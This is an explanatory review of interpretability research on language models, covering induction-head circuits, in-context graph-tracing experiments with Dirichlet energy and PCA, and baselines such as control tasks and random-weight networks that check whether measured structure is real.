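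Singh and colleagues "clamped" parts of the circuit, fixing them to work perfectly from the start of training, and watched the rest learn. The results pointed to three components: copying the previous token forward, matching the query to the key, and copying the label to the output. With the other two clamped, each component improved smoothly. The sudden change seems to happen because the components depend on one another. A simplified version of their mathematical model has one number per component, $a$, $b$ and $c$, and a loss of $\frac{1}{2}(1-abc)^2$. The slope of the loss with respect to $a$ is $-(1-abc)\,bc$. If $b$ and $c$ are both 0.1, increasing $a$ barely reduces the loss. When all three start small, they therefore grow slowly until they are large enough to speed one another up.

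They also found considerable redundancy. Accuracy was about 98% both with only the strongest induction head active and with every induction head active except that one. Three previous-token heads supplied signals to the induction heads, with no one-to-one pairing. So if removing a single head changes nothing, the model may still use what that head does, because another head may be supplying the same signal.

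### Beyond literal copying

Later experiments weakened the case that the circuit explains in-context learning as a whole. But Crosbie and Shutova, in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, found large effects in bigger models. Removing a small share of the induction heads from Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B lowered performance on abstract patterns by up to about 32%, close to chance. After the removal, the models got little benefit from examples in the prompt on language tasks.

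In 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads with *function-vector heads*, whose outputs encode the task the examples demonstrate. Few heads ranked at the top for both functions, but heads that scored highly on one tended to score fairly highly on the other. Removing induction heads therefore also removes some of the function-vector mechanism. When they spared the top function-vector heads, removing induction heads from models with over a billion parameters reduced accuracy on new examples only about as much as removing random heads did. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still reduced accuracy substantially.

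This doesn't overturn the result of Olsson and colleagues, because the two teams measured different things. On the difference between early and late tokens, induction heads still mattered more than function-vector heads in all but the smallest models, although the gap narrowed with size. That result did not extend to learning a task from examples. The two kinds of head may be related. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads around step 16,000, and many function-vector heads had started out as induction heads. But *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) reports several function-vector heads with no induction pattern on repeated random tokens.

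Some induction heads copy more than the next token. Llama splits the rare word "waxwing" into three tokens, "w", "ax" and "wing". In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) looked for heads that already raise the probability of "ax" at the position just before the word begins. They used *activation patching*, taking a head's output from a prompt that had contained the word earlier and inserting it into one that had not. These heads attend to the ends of words and seem to carry the word as a unit. Removing them damaged translation and the naming of synonyms but left verbatim copying intact. With the 32 strongest token-copying heads removed instead, Llama-2-7B paraphrased a sentence it was asked to repeat, and Llama-3-8B turned a loop in Python code into an equivalent single line. The separation between the two kinds of heads was less clear in Pythia.

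The tag can also carry more than the identity of one token. In *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models*, Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025) built sequences out of chunks such as "b c a" and "c b a". The token after "c" is "a" in the first chunk and "b" in the second, so attending equally to every token that has followed "c" doesn't work. Qwen2.5 models learned to predict these sequences within the prompt, and some induction heads in later layers learned to attend only to successors from the right kind of chunk.

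An experiment by Saanum and colleagues is particularly relevant to what the tag contains. They removed a head in layer 13 that attended to the previous token and observed the effect on an induction head in layer 14. If the removed head had only passed on the preceding token, the induction head should have lost its ability to find successors. It mostly kept that ability but could hardly pick out the successor from the right chunk. Presumably other heads still supplied the preceding token, consistent with the redundancy that Singh and colleagues found.

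This makes sense because a previous-token head copies from the residual stream at the previous position, which by layer 13 contains whatever earlier heads have written there. The tag is $P x_{j-1}$, which reduces to $P$ times a single token vector only in the simplest models.

Other circuits can put a similar signal to a different use. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Induction Heads*, trained a two-layer model on a task in which the label of each item depended on which of three rules was in force. The prompt gave four items with their labels and then asked about an item that wasn't among them, so there was no answer to copy. The model learned in three stages:

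| Accuracy | What the model used |
|---|---|
| 30–40% | Only the item in question |
| About 75% | That item and the labels in the prompt, but not which label belonged to which item |
| 100% | Each label combined with the item before it |

In the final stage, the first layer combined each item with its label, much as a previous-token head does, but the second layer used the result to identify which rule applied. The effect of such a signal on the output therefore depends on the components that read it.

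### Does the tag represent anything?

In the simple case of A B C A, the tag carries information about which token came before B. $Pe_A$ differs from $Pe_D$, so a researcher who knows $P$ can identify that token from the activation. This is almost guaranteed, because the tag is a transformed copy of the token's vector.

In this small model, the tag also clearly meets the standard of use. The induction head's keys depend on it, and its effect matches the content proposed for it. The equations imply that if a researcher replaced $Pe_A$ with $Pe_D$ at B's position, the second A would no longer lead the model to predict B, but a later D would.

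It is less obvious whether the tag can be wrong. Olsson and colleagues describe an example from the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, where "Mrs" occurs twice before "Dursley" and then, for the first time, before "Potter". Models get worse at predicting "Potter" here once induction heads have formed, because they predict the first token of "Dursley" again. The error is in the prediction that the pattern will continue; the tag on "Dursley" is still correct, at least if it means that this token comes after "Mrs".

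The tag itself would be wrong only if the previous-token head copied from the wrong place. This could happen, since the head in the model that Elhage and colleagues studied attended mainly to the previous token, but also a little to the current one and the one two back. Suppose that in some text containing A B C, most of the head's attention at C fell on A. C would then carry the tag "comes after A", and a later A would lead the model to predict C. This looks like misrepresentation if the tag means "the token just before this one was A", but the tag is correct if it means "A came shortly before". Elhage and colleagues also mention models with heads that attend a little further back, presumably to match longer stretches of text, so a tag from two places back may even be useful.

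The best argument that the tag is a modest representation is based on how training produced it. Training adjusted the previous-token head and the induction head together, and in the experiments by Singh and colleagues each was of little use without the other. The tags lowered the loss because they matched the token that came before. It is therefore reasonable to say that their function is to track that token, and that a tag with the wrong token has failed at it. The tag's content also explains why the circuit works on random tokens, since the tag records a relation between neighbouring positions, whatever the tokens are. On this view the tag represents only that A stands immediately before this position, and nothing about apples or birds, even if those are the tokens.

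A sceptic can accept every step of the mechanism and still see only a causal link in a copying routine. One head copies a vector, a second multiplies it by another vector, and a large product leads to more copying. Similarly, a door key opens a lock because their shapes match, and we don't need to say that the key represents the lock. The altered architecture of Olsson and colleagues strengthens this objection, because it mixes neighbouring attention keys by a fixed formula and does induction with no tag in the residual stream. If "comes after A" is content, it seems that a weighted average of two attention keys must have it too, and then very little is needed for something to have content. This is close to Ramsey's triviality objection.

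The comparison with a key and lock isn't quite fair, because a key's shape doesn't change with its surroundings, while the tag is different for every text and its effects differ to match. But the sceptic could reply that a relay passing on a varying voltage also has effects that vary with its input, and many people would hesitate to call that a representation.

More detail about the circuit would not end this disagreement, because both sides use the same equations and so predict the same result for every ablation and every replaced tag. They disagree about whether a selected function and a single component that reads the signal are enough for content, which is a question for a theory of representation. Someone who requires information, use and a standard of correctness should probably count the tag as a representation, but someone who requires that a state support various kinds of behaviour,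 or that the system detect its own errors, should not, at least in the simplest circuit.

Those who accept the tag as a representation must still decide what it represents. It might mean "the token before this one is A" or "this is what to expect after A". Training rewarded good predictions, so one could defend either as the tag's function. In the *Harry Potter* example, the first reading is true and the second is false, but the activations and their effects are the same on both. The frog's brain states pose a similar problem.

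I would not rely much on the second reading, because the tag is already in place before A appears again and has no effect unless A reappears. The first reading is more modest and explains where the head attends. It also limits what induction could show about Park and colleagues' word grid. After a long walk, every tag could correctly match the word before it, and together the tags would cover every pair of neighbours the walk had visited, without any state representing the whole grid.

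## Measuring structure that forms in context: the graph-tracing experiment

Park and colleagues' measurements of the word grid are fairly solid, and other researchers have reproduced the main ones. Their conclusions about how the model uses the pattern are less secure.

### The task

Their grid had four rows of four words, with each word linked to the ones directly beside, above and below it. A random walk starts on one word and moves at each step to a neighbour picked at random. The model reads up to about 1,400 words of the walk and has to predict the next one. This is the *graph-tracing task*. (A graph here is a set of points with links between some of them.)

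Park and colleagues also used a ring of ten words and a honeycomb of thirty. For the ring, they replaced the walk with random pairs of neighbours, such as "apple, banana" and then "orange, onion". Besides Llama-3.1-8B, they tested its instruction-tuned version, a smaller Llama model and two Gemma 2 models, and found similar results.

They scored the model by adding up the probability it gave to all valid next words. If the walk is at $w_t$ and $N(w_t)$ is the set of its neighbours, then

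$$\mathrm{acc}_t = \sum_{w \in N(w_t)} p(w \mid w_1 \dots w_t).$$

If "car" has the neighbours "apple" and "bird", and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3, its accuracy at that step is 0.8. Guessing at random among the sixteen words would score about 0.19. *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* reports a reproduction in which Llama-3.1-8B reached about 0.90 after roughly 1,000 tokens.

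This measure is lenient. A model that gave all its probability to one neighbour would score 1 without ever predicting the others. In a walk, an even easier way to score perfectly is to predict the word just before the current one, which is always a valid next word because every link works in both directions. High accuracy shows that the model follows the rule, but not that it has information about the whole grid.

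### From activations to a picture

A word's hidden activation differs from one occurrence to the next, so Park and colleagues averaged its activations at a given layer over the most recent 50 tokens to get the word's *class-mean activation*. On the sixteen-word grid, a word appears only about three times in 50 steps and might not appear at all, so they ran a batch of prompts, one starting from each word. Ransome instead averaged the activations from each word's last four occurrences and also found the grid.

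The class means for the grid are sixteen points in a 4,096-dimensional space. Park and colleagues plotted them using principal component analysis (PCA). The first principal component is the direction in which the points are most spread out, and the second is the direction with the most remaining spread at right angles to the first. Plotting each word by its position along these two directions keeps as much of the spread as a flat projection can.

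At layer 26 of 32, the picture came to resemble the grid as the prompt grew from 200 to 1,400 tokens. This arrangement, in which neighbours on the graph lie close together, is a *graph geometry*. It was less clear in early layers, where the words' ordinary meanings still influenced their positions. On the ring, for example, "apple" and "orange" were close together at layer 6 but on opposite sides by layer 26, matching their positions on the graph.

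The grid in the picture was also uneven, wider in the middle and narrower at the edges. Park and colleagues attribute this to how often each word appears. Each inner word has four neighbours and each corner word has two, so a long walk visits an inner word about twice as often as a corner word. If they are right, the geometry reflects both how often the model saw each word and where the word sits on the grid.

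### Dirichlet energy

A picture can mislead, so Park and colleagues also measured how close neighbouring words were in the full space. The *Dirichlet energy* of the class means $h_i$ is

$$E_G(H) = \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\,\lVert h_i - h_j \rVert^2,$$

where $A_{ij}$ is 1 if words $i$ and $j$ are neighbours and 0 if they aren't. It is low when neighbours are close together.

The energy also falls if all the activations shrink. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* therefore divides the energy by the total squared distance between all pairs of words, which gives the share of the total that comes from neighbouring pairs. In a ring of four words, A–B–C–D and back to A, four of the six pairs are neighbours.

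| Arrangement | Neighbouring pairs | All pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four mutually perpendicular unit vectors | 4 × 2 = 8 | 6 × 2 = 12 | 2/3 |
| Corners of a square with side 1, in ring order | 4 × 1 = 4 | 4 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 8 | 1/2 |
| The same square with C and D swapped | 2 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 6 | 8 | 3/4 |
| A and B at one point, C and D at another, 1 apart | 2 | 4 | 1/2 |

Perpendicular vectors are a good starting point because random vectors in thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular. Moving the words to the corners of a square in ring order lowers the share from 2/3 to 1/2, the lowest possible for this ring. Swapping two words keeps the shape the same but raises the share to 3/4, so the measure depends on where each word is. The last arrangement also reaches 1/2 but doesn't look like a ring, so low energy shows that neighbours are close but doesn't guarantee that the whole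 graph is visible.

On the sixteen-word grid, 24 of the 120 pairs are neighbours, so perpendicular vectors give a share of 0.2. The lowest possible share is about 0.04.

If all the words had the same activation, the energy would be zero, but the activations would contain nothing about the graph. Park and colleagues rule this out for their results because the energy never reached zero and the words remained distinct in the pictures. They also repeated the measurement after centring the activations and dividing by their standard deviation, and report a similar but noisier trend. The drop was also proportionally smaller. For the grid in Llama-3.1-8B, the plotted energies ranged from about 0.01 to 0.05 before this step and from about 0.09 to 0.13 after it, so the rescaled energy can't have fallen by much more than a third in either of the two plotted layers. Part of the original drop may have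 come from something other than neighbours moving closer together relative to the other words.

*Language Models Struggle* adds a measure that covers the whole graph, the correlation between the distance separating two words' class means and the number of steps between those words on the graph. Lepori's team tried both measures on three Gemma 3 models and OLMo-2-13B, using grids and lines of 16 or 25 words. The activations generally matched the graph better as the prompt grew, but in some cases the match later got worse. In OLMo-2-13B, the geometry for a line of 16 words formed quickly and collapsed much later in the prompt. A claim about such a geometry should therefore also specify the prompt length.

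### Does the pattern come first?

In all five models and on all three graphs, Park and colleagues found that energy reached its minimum before accuracy began to climb steeply. They take this to suggest that the model first learns the structure and that the reorganised activations then let it predict well.

The experiment compared two curves plotted against prompt length, so the pattern comes "first" only in the sense that it appears in shorter prompts than good predictions do. This doesn't show that the model, while processing one prompt, forms the pattern and then uses it to make predictions. A longer prompt contains more examples of every link, which could make the geometric pattern clearer and improve the predictions through separate mechanisms. The pattern would then appear first because it needs fewer examples.

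The gap between the curves is also a small problem for the proposed explanation. The model was still predicting badly when the energy was at its lowest, so the pattern can't be enough for good predictions. Park and colleagues could reply that later layers need more examples before they can use the pattern, which may be true but isn't shown by the curves.

### Why the picture looks like a grid

Park and colleagues also propose that the model "internally runs an *energy minimization process*" in search of the right structure. Their formal hypothesis is only that energy falls as the prompt grows, which is close to what they measured. The claim that the model searches for a structure is stronger, and they prove a theorem about PCA to support it.

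Suppose each word gets a single number, and the squares of all the numbers have to add up to one. The assignment with the lowest energy, $z^{(1)}$, gives every word the same number and says nothing about the graph. Let $z^{(2)}$ be the assignment with the lowest energy among those perpendicular to $z^{(1)}$, and $z^{(3)}$ the next one after that. Mathematicians often draw graphs by using $z^{(2)}$ and $z^{(3)}$ as coordinates, which is called a spectral embedding. For the ring of four words, one can choose

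$$z^{(2)} = \tfrac{1}{2}(1, 1, -1, -1), \qquad z^{(3)} = \tfrac{1}{2}(1, -1, -1, 1),$$

which puts A, B, C and D at the corners of a square, in ring order.

The theorem concerns class means $H$ that have the lowest possible energy without collapsing to a point. The condition against collapse is that the singular values of $H$, which measure its size in different directions, must stay at or above fixed levels $\epsilon_1 > \epsilon_2 > \dots > \epsilon_s > 0$. Park and colleagues prove that the first principal component is then $z^{(2)}$, the second is $z^{(3)}$, and so on. The main step is to write the energy as

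$$E_G(H) = \sum_k \sigma_k^2\, E_G(u_k),$$

where each $u_k$ is a pattern over the words and $\sigma_k$ is its size. The total is lowest when the largest sizes go to the patterns with the lowest energy. PCA subtracts the average before it looks for components, and this removes the constant pattern $z^{(1)}$. The next two patterns therefore supply the picture.

The real activations came close to this prediction. The cosine similarity between the components and the spectral embedding (where 1 is a perfect match) was about 0.95 for both components on the grid, 0.94 and 0.93 on the ring, and about 0.75 on the honeycomb. The ring values come from layer 10, one of the layers where the ring was visible, and the grid and honeycomb values come from the last layer.

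The theorem explains why a low-energy arrangement looks like the graph when projected with PCA. It is not evidence that the model searches for such an arrangement, because any process that leaves neighbours close together would produce a similar picture. Arditi proposes one such process, in which the activations of neighbouring words are mixed.

### A slow start, and the case against copying

On larger graphs, accuracy plotted against the logarithm of prompt length rose slowly at first and then much faster. Park and colleagues fitted two straight lines to each curve and took their intersection as the transition point. It came after about 26 examples for the sixteen-word grid and about 13 for the ten-word ring. The transition point increased with graph size as a power law.

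Park and colleagues suggest an analogy with percolation, in which links appear one by one between separate points until, fairly suddenly, most of the points belong to one connected piece. The analogy is relevant because their theorem implies that if the links seen so far leave the graph in several pieces, the lowest-energy patterns only distinguish the pieces, and PCA won't show anything like the full graph. They call the analogy loose and say that testing it properly would require graphs whose sizes differ at least a hundredfold. It also suits prompts made of separate pairs better than a single random walk, whose steps always form one connected piece.

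The more important question is whether copying could explain the accuracy. Park and colleagues considered a "memorisation solution" in which the model gives a valid neighbour whenever the current word has appeared before, and a variant that needs two earlier appearances. If a graph has $n$ words and the prompt contains $l$ words picked at random, the expected accuracies are

$$p_1 = 1 - \left(\frac{n-1}{n}\right)^{l}, \qquad p_2 = p_1 - \frac{l}{n}\left(\frac{n-1}{n}\right)^{l-1}.$$

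For a 25-word grid and a 50-word prompt, these are about 87% and 60%. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy matched neither curve on that grid or on a 50-word ring. On honeycombs of 48 to 286 words, it was generally lower than both. Park and colleagues conclude that the model probably does something "more intriguing" than copying.

This conclusion seems too strong. The two curves describe a perfect copier that goes from no ability to full ability after one or two examples. If an induction circuit gave the right word more probability with each further example, its accuracy would rise more slowly and fall below the curves, as the model's did. Accuracy well above the first curve would have been better evidence against copying, since the model would then be naming neighbours it had not yet seen, though one would still have to rule out that it was going back to the previous word. The formulas also assume that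 words are picked independently at random, but a random walk tends to stay in one area for a while, so it takes longer to reach every word.

Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) treat such curves more cautiously in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*. They ran the task on 3-by-3 and 4-by-4 grids with models of up to three billion parameters, and calculated from the walks how often the current word had already appeared with another word after it. They say these curves show when copying becomes possible, not the upper limit of what a model can learn about the graph.

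### Days of the week in the wrong order

Park and colleagues also draw a conclusion about meaning, inspired by conceptual role semantics, the view that a concept's meaning depends on its role among other concepts. If a prompt introduces a new product called "strawberry", the word should stop meaning the fruit while the prompt is about the product. They hold that a long walk similarly gives "apple" a new role, and so a new meaning, within the prompt.

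Days of the week make this a harder test, because a model already has strong associations between them. Earlier work had found that the activations for the seven days form a circle in calendar order. Park and colleagues shuffled the days into a new ring and gave Llama-3.1-8B random pairs of neighbours from it. At first the model's predictions followed the calendar. As the examples accumulated, that tendency dropped quickly, and the model gradually began to predict neighbours on the new ring.

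At layer 21, the first two principal components of the activations still showed the calendar order, and the third and fourth showed the new ring. As the prompt grew, the Dirichlet energy for the new ring fell mainly in the third and fourth components. In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) found a similar separation when a prompt mixed walks on two competing graphs.

This result is a good reason not to rely on a plot of the first two components. Someone who looked only at those would have concluded that the prompt had changed nothing, even though the model's predictions had changed. PCA ranks directions by how much the activations vary along them, and a direction with less variation may matter more for the output.

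The experiment is less clear as evidence about meaning. The old associations remained in the activations while the model's predictions followed the new ring. This could mean either that "Monday" acquired a new meaning or that it kept its meaning while the model learned which words tend to come together in this prompt. The task also tests only which words may come next to a given word, which is a small part of that word's role.

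### Moving a word on the map

The most direct evidence that the pattern affects the predictions is in an appendix. Park and colleagues took the activation of the last word in a prompt and changed only its first two principal components, to match the average for another word on the graph (the target). If the model uses the map, it should then predict neighbours of the target. They did this for 1,000 random prompts and every possible target on each graph. The table shows how often the model's most likely next word was a neighbour of the target.

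| Change to the activation | Ring | Grid | Honeycomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match two components to the target | 61% | 57% | 30% |
| Match three components to the target | 77% | 68% | 42% |
| No change | 20% | 17% | 7% |
| Random vector | 17% | 16% | 6% |

On the grid, the total probability of the target's neighbours rose from 0.16 to 0.55 with two components and to 0.65 with three. These are large effects for such a small change. The random vector had almost no effect, so general damage to the activation can't explain the increases.

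This is much better evidence that the model uses the pattern than the order of the two curves, because the experiment changes the pattern and gets a specific result that the map hypothesis predicts. But Park and colleagues call the method "rather rudimentary" and conclude that the components have some causal role but don't fully explain the predictions. Even with three components, the model's top prediction on the grid was not one of the target's neighbours about a third of the time.

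It is also uncertain what the change did, because every target position belongs to a word. Moving an activation towards the average for "sand" might change the grid position that later layers use, or it might just make the activation more like the one for the word "sand". In the second case, an induction head could find earlier occurrences of "sand" and copy what followed them. Both explanations predict that the neighbours of "sand" become more likely. The result therefore supports the claim that the model uses something in these components, but it doesn't establish that the model uses them as a map.

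### Other ways a prompt changes the geometry

Class means leave out the order in which the model reads the words. Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, measured the path that activations take from one token to the next, mainly in Gemma 2 27B. If $x_k$ is the activation at position $k$ and $v_k = x_{k+1} - x_k$ is the step to the next position, the angle between successive steps is

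$$c_k = \arccos\left(\frac{v_{k+1} \cdot v_k}{\lVert v_{k+1}\rVert\,\lVert v_k\rVert}\right).$$

An angle of zero means the path continues in a straight line. They call it straightening when the average angle at some layer is smaller than at the first layer. They think a straighter path makes the next token easier to predict, since the model can extend the line.

Straightening and graph geometry are different properties, but graph geometry can produce straightening. If three different words have perpendicular activations of equal length, the angle between one step and the next is 120 degrees. If a walk passes through three different words on a flat map of the grid, that angle is 0 or 90 degrees. So paths get straighter if a map forms, although they could also get straighter for other reasons.

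Hosseini and colleagues placed 36 words on a 6-by-6 grid and tested the model on short walks on the grid after prompts of up to 1,024 tokens. With longer prompts, the model gave neighbours higher scores and non-neighbours lower ones, and the activation paths through the middle layers became straighter. They also used PCA to recover the grid from the activations, most clearly near the end of the network. Across five prompt lengths, straightening and the scores for neighbours had a correlation of 0.99, but any two quantities that rise steadily with prompt length will correlate strongly over five points. The team did not intervene on the activations and lists this as a limitation.

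To test for copying, the paper compares test sequences that were new to the model with sequences that had already appeared once early in the prompt. The repetition made almost no difference, and the paper infers that the model doesn't rely solely on copying. This is weak evidence, because the new sequences contained no run of four words from the prompt but could still contain pairs of words from it. The grid has 120 possible steps, counting both directions, so a walk of about 1,000 tokens takes each step eight or nine times on average. A model that copies pairs would gain little from seeing each pair once more.

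A second experiment gives better evidence. It used a walk on a hidden 4-by-4 grid, where each square had four related words, such as four animals or four foods. At each step the prompt showed one of the square's four words at random. Hosseini and colleagues left certain pairs of words from neighbouring squares out of the prompt, then tested the model on those pairs. The model still gave them higher scores than pairs from non-neighbouring squares, though by a smaller margin than for ordinary transitions. Copying exact pairs can't explain this, but the model could have used a looser kind of copying, because the words on each square were similar in meaning. If "cat" has followed "bread", a model that treats "cat" and "dog" as similar may also predict "dog" after "bread". The experiment shows that the model generalises beyond the pairs in the prompt, but not whether it uses a map to do so.

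Straightening did not carry over to the answers in question-and-answer tasks. In one task, the prompt gave eight examples of countries with their capitals and then asked for another capital. With more examples, the path through the fixed formatting between question and answer got steadily straighter, but the path through the answer showed no significant change, even though the analysis included only correct answers. With riddles, the path through the answer became less straight. Hosseini and colleagues conclude that models use different strategies for different kinds of prompt, and that only some of these show up as straightening. A model can therefore answer correctly without straightening, so the absence of straightening is not evidence that the model learned nothing from the prompt.

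## Checking that the measurement did not create the structure

To get a picture of a grid from a model's activations, some researchers choose a layer, average the activations for each word, and project the averages onto two directions. Others train a probe instead. Any of these steps can produce a pattern that the model doesn't have, or has only in a different form, but researchers can detect each problem by comparing the result with a suitable baseline.

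### Probes that learn the task themselves

A probe learns from labelled examples, so a high score can reflect what the probe learned as well as what the activations contain. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes to predict parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from the activations of ELMo, an older language model. Many words nearly always have the same part of speech, so a probe that can identify the word from the activations can do well by memorising one label per word, even if they don't mark parts of speech.

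Their *control task* measures how well a probe can memorise. Each word in the vocabulary gets one of the 45 part-of-speech labels at random and keeps it wherever it occurs. The model can't have learned labels that the researchers assigned after it was trained, so success on this task should come from the probe. *Selectivity* is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

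| Probe | Activations | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP with 1,000 hidden units | ELMo, layer 1 | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP with 10 hidden units | ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |
| Linear | ELMo, layer 2 | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |
| Linear | Untrained network | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |

All five probes predict the real labels about equally well. But the larger MLP can learn almost any labelling of the vocabulary, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about what ELMo encodes. Probes are also slightly more accurate on layer 1 than on layer 2, which could mean that layer 1 encodes parts of speech better. Hewitt and Liang suggest this may instead be because words are easier to identify in layer 1.

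A probe could memorise labels even more easily on the word grid. The sixteen words have distinct activations in 4,096 dimensions, so a linear probe trained to predict which of the four rows a word is in could learn any assignment of rows to words. It would score close to 100% on both the true rows and random ones, giving a selectivity of about zero. A better test is to train the probe on twelve words and evaluate it on the other four, where memorised labels don't help and guessing is right about 25% of the time.

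Low selectivity doesn't prove that the feature is missing. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on a control task comes only from the probe. Activations that make words easy to identify will help with any task defined on words, so part of the control score may come from the model.

Probes can use shortcuts other than word identity, and the control has to match the shortcut available. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by recognising position. One of the controls therefore shuffles the labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, so they did find something beyond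 position. The average margin was 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1.

### Information that needs no training

A network with random weights still computes its activations from the input, so they can preserve much of the input's information. If a probe works equally well on such a network, its success on the trained network is not evidence that training taught the model to encode the feature.

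*Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) found that probes could read chemical properties from the activations of a network trained to design molecules. But the score for drug-likeness was 0.586 for the trained network and 0.581 for an untrained copy given the same 32,054 molecules, so the paper doesn't treat high probe scores as evidence that the network acquired chemical knowledge.

A probe can score well on new examples even when the model has not learned the task. In *Learning to Read Out* (2026), probes on an untrained language model scored 0.86 to 0.89 on tasks that involve comparing two numbers. The test pairs were new, but their numbers had appeared in training pairs, so the probe could learn a value for each number and do the comparison itself.

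*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) explains that random guessing is the wrong baseline here, because beating it shows only that the information is present, not whether the model computed it or it was already in the input. The paper therefore compares a trained model with 100 copies that keep its token vectors but have random weights in their layers. In a test on spatial information, the trained model's advantage was slight in the early layers, but by the final layers it was about 25 standard deviations above the random copies. This is strong evidence that training added something, though a statistically clear difference can still be small.

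The same check has produced awkward results for *sparse autoencoders*, a popular tool for finding features. These are separate networks that learn to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions from a very large set. Researchers then have a language model describe what each direction responds to, and score how well the description predicts where the direction is active. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in many settings, Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters had similar scores to copies with random weights.

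When Heap and colleagues replaced each token's vector with fresh noise every time the token occurred, scores fell to about chance, so the scores do measure something. A random network keeps a stable link between words and activations, and that link seems to be enough for a good score. "Responds to the word Monday" can therefore accurately describe a direction without showing anything the model learned. Heap and colleagues did find that directions in the later layers of trained models responded to a wider range of tokens, while those in random models mostly responded to one or a few.

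Sparse autoencoders also need a baseline. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) applied restricted autoencoders to trained models, either fixing some parts at random values or keeping the directions close to random starting points. The restricted versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for ordinary ones, and 0.73 on a test of targeted edits to the model, compared with 0.72. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because directions that were only kept close to their starting points could still learn a good deal. But the researchers also tested autoencoders on artificial data made from 3,200 known directions, and three of the four designs accounted for about 71% of the variance while recovering only 7–9% of the directions.

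Failing a random-network control undermines the claim that the model *learned* to encode the feature. It doesn't show that the information is absent, because the untrained network's activations carry it. A trained model might use information that was available from the start.

### Shapes that come from PCA

PCA can turn data with no interesting structure into a smooth curve. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, studied a walk through a high-dimensional space in which every step goes in a random direction. For a long walk in a space with many more dimensions than steps, the share of the variance along component $k$ approaches

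$$\rho_k = \frac{6}{\pi^2 k^2}.$$

The first component therefore accounts for about 61% of the variance and the second for about 15%, although the walk is equally likely to move in any direction. At step $t$ of $n$, the walk's position along component $k$ is proportional to $\cos(\pi k t/n)$. Plotting the first component against the second gives a parabola, which someone could easily mistake for evidence of an orderly process with a turning point. The parabola arises because nearby points on the walk share most of their history.

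Pooling can add components too. An appendix to *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* considers brain cells that all respond with the same signal $z(t)$, but with slightly different delays $\tau_i$ because researchers recorded them in different sessions. Each response is then approximately

$$a_i z(t+\tau_i) \approx a_i z(t) + a_i \tau_i z'(t),$$

where $a_i$ is the strength of the cell's response. There is only one signal, but PCA finds a second component shaped like its rate of change, $z'(t)$.

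Very different data can also produce the same principal components. *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (Dyer and Kording, 2023) illustrates this with a plain cloud of points and the outline of a dinosaur. A PCA plot therefore needs support from another measurement. For example, *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) treats a PCA trend as meaningful only because the models' errors on unfamiliar inputs followed a matching trend.

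Smooth shapes aren't always artefacts, though. The months of the year form a circle in language models' activations. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) trace this circle to a pattern in text, where how often two months occur together depends only on the interval between them. In word-embedding models, the circle remained even after the team removed every sentence that mentioned two months. The circle is real, but its existence doesn't show that a model uses it to work out dates.

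### Averages the model may never compute

If a word's activation is (2, 0) after one neighbour and (0, 2) after another, and both are equally common, its average is (1, 1), a vector that never occurs. The averages for many words can therefore form a grid even if the individual activations don't. This concern applies to the word grid, since *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* shows that activations for the same word fall into separate clusters depending on the word before. Averages over several prompts, such as those of Park and colleagues, are even further from anything the model computes, because they combine activations from different runs.

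Averaging also makes weak patterns look strong. Suppose the average activations for two words differ by 0.2 along some direction, while the individual activations for each word have a standard deviation of 1. The difference is very hard to detect at a single position. Averages of 100 independent activations have a standard deviation of only 0.1, so the difference becomes much easier to see. A researcher might then find a clear pattern that is too faint at any one position for a later layer to use.

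Attention heads also compute weighted averages over earlier positions, so a head that spread its attention evenly over a word's earlier occurrences could form something like the word's class mean. But researchers would have to show that a particular head does this. Without that evidence, they should repeat the measurement on single activations and check whether the structure remains.

### Similarity by chance

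The evidence for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that models converge on similar representations, includes scores from centred kernel alignment (CKA). CKA measures how similar each pair of inputs is within each model, then compares the two models' tables of similarities. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that these scores can rise with model size even when the models' activations are unrelated.

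One reason is that in a very wide model, meaning one whose activations have many dimensions, random activations for different inputs are nearly perpendicular. Each table then has high values on the diagonal and values near zero elsewhere, so two such tables look alike whatever the inputs are. For random activations with $n$ inputs and $d$ dimensions in each model, the expected score is roughly $d/(n+d)$, or 0.8 for 1,024 inputs and 4,096 dimensions.

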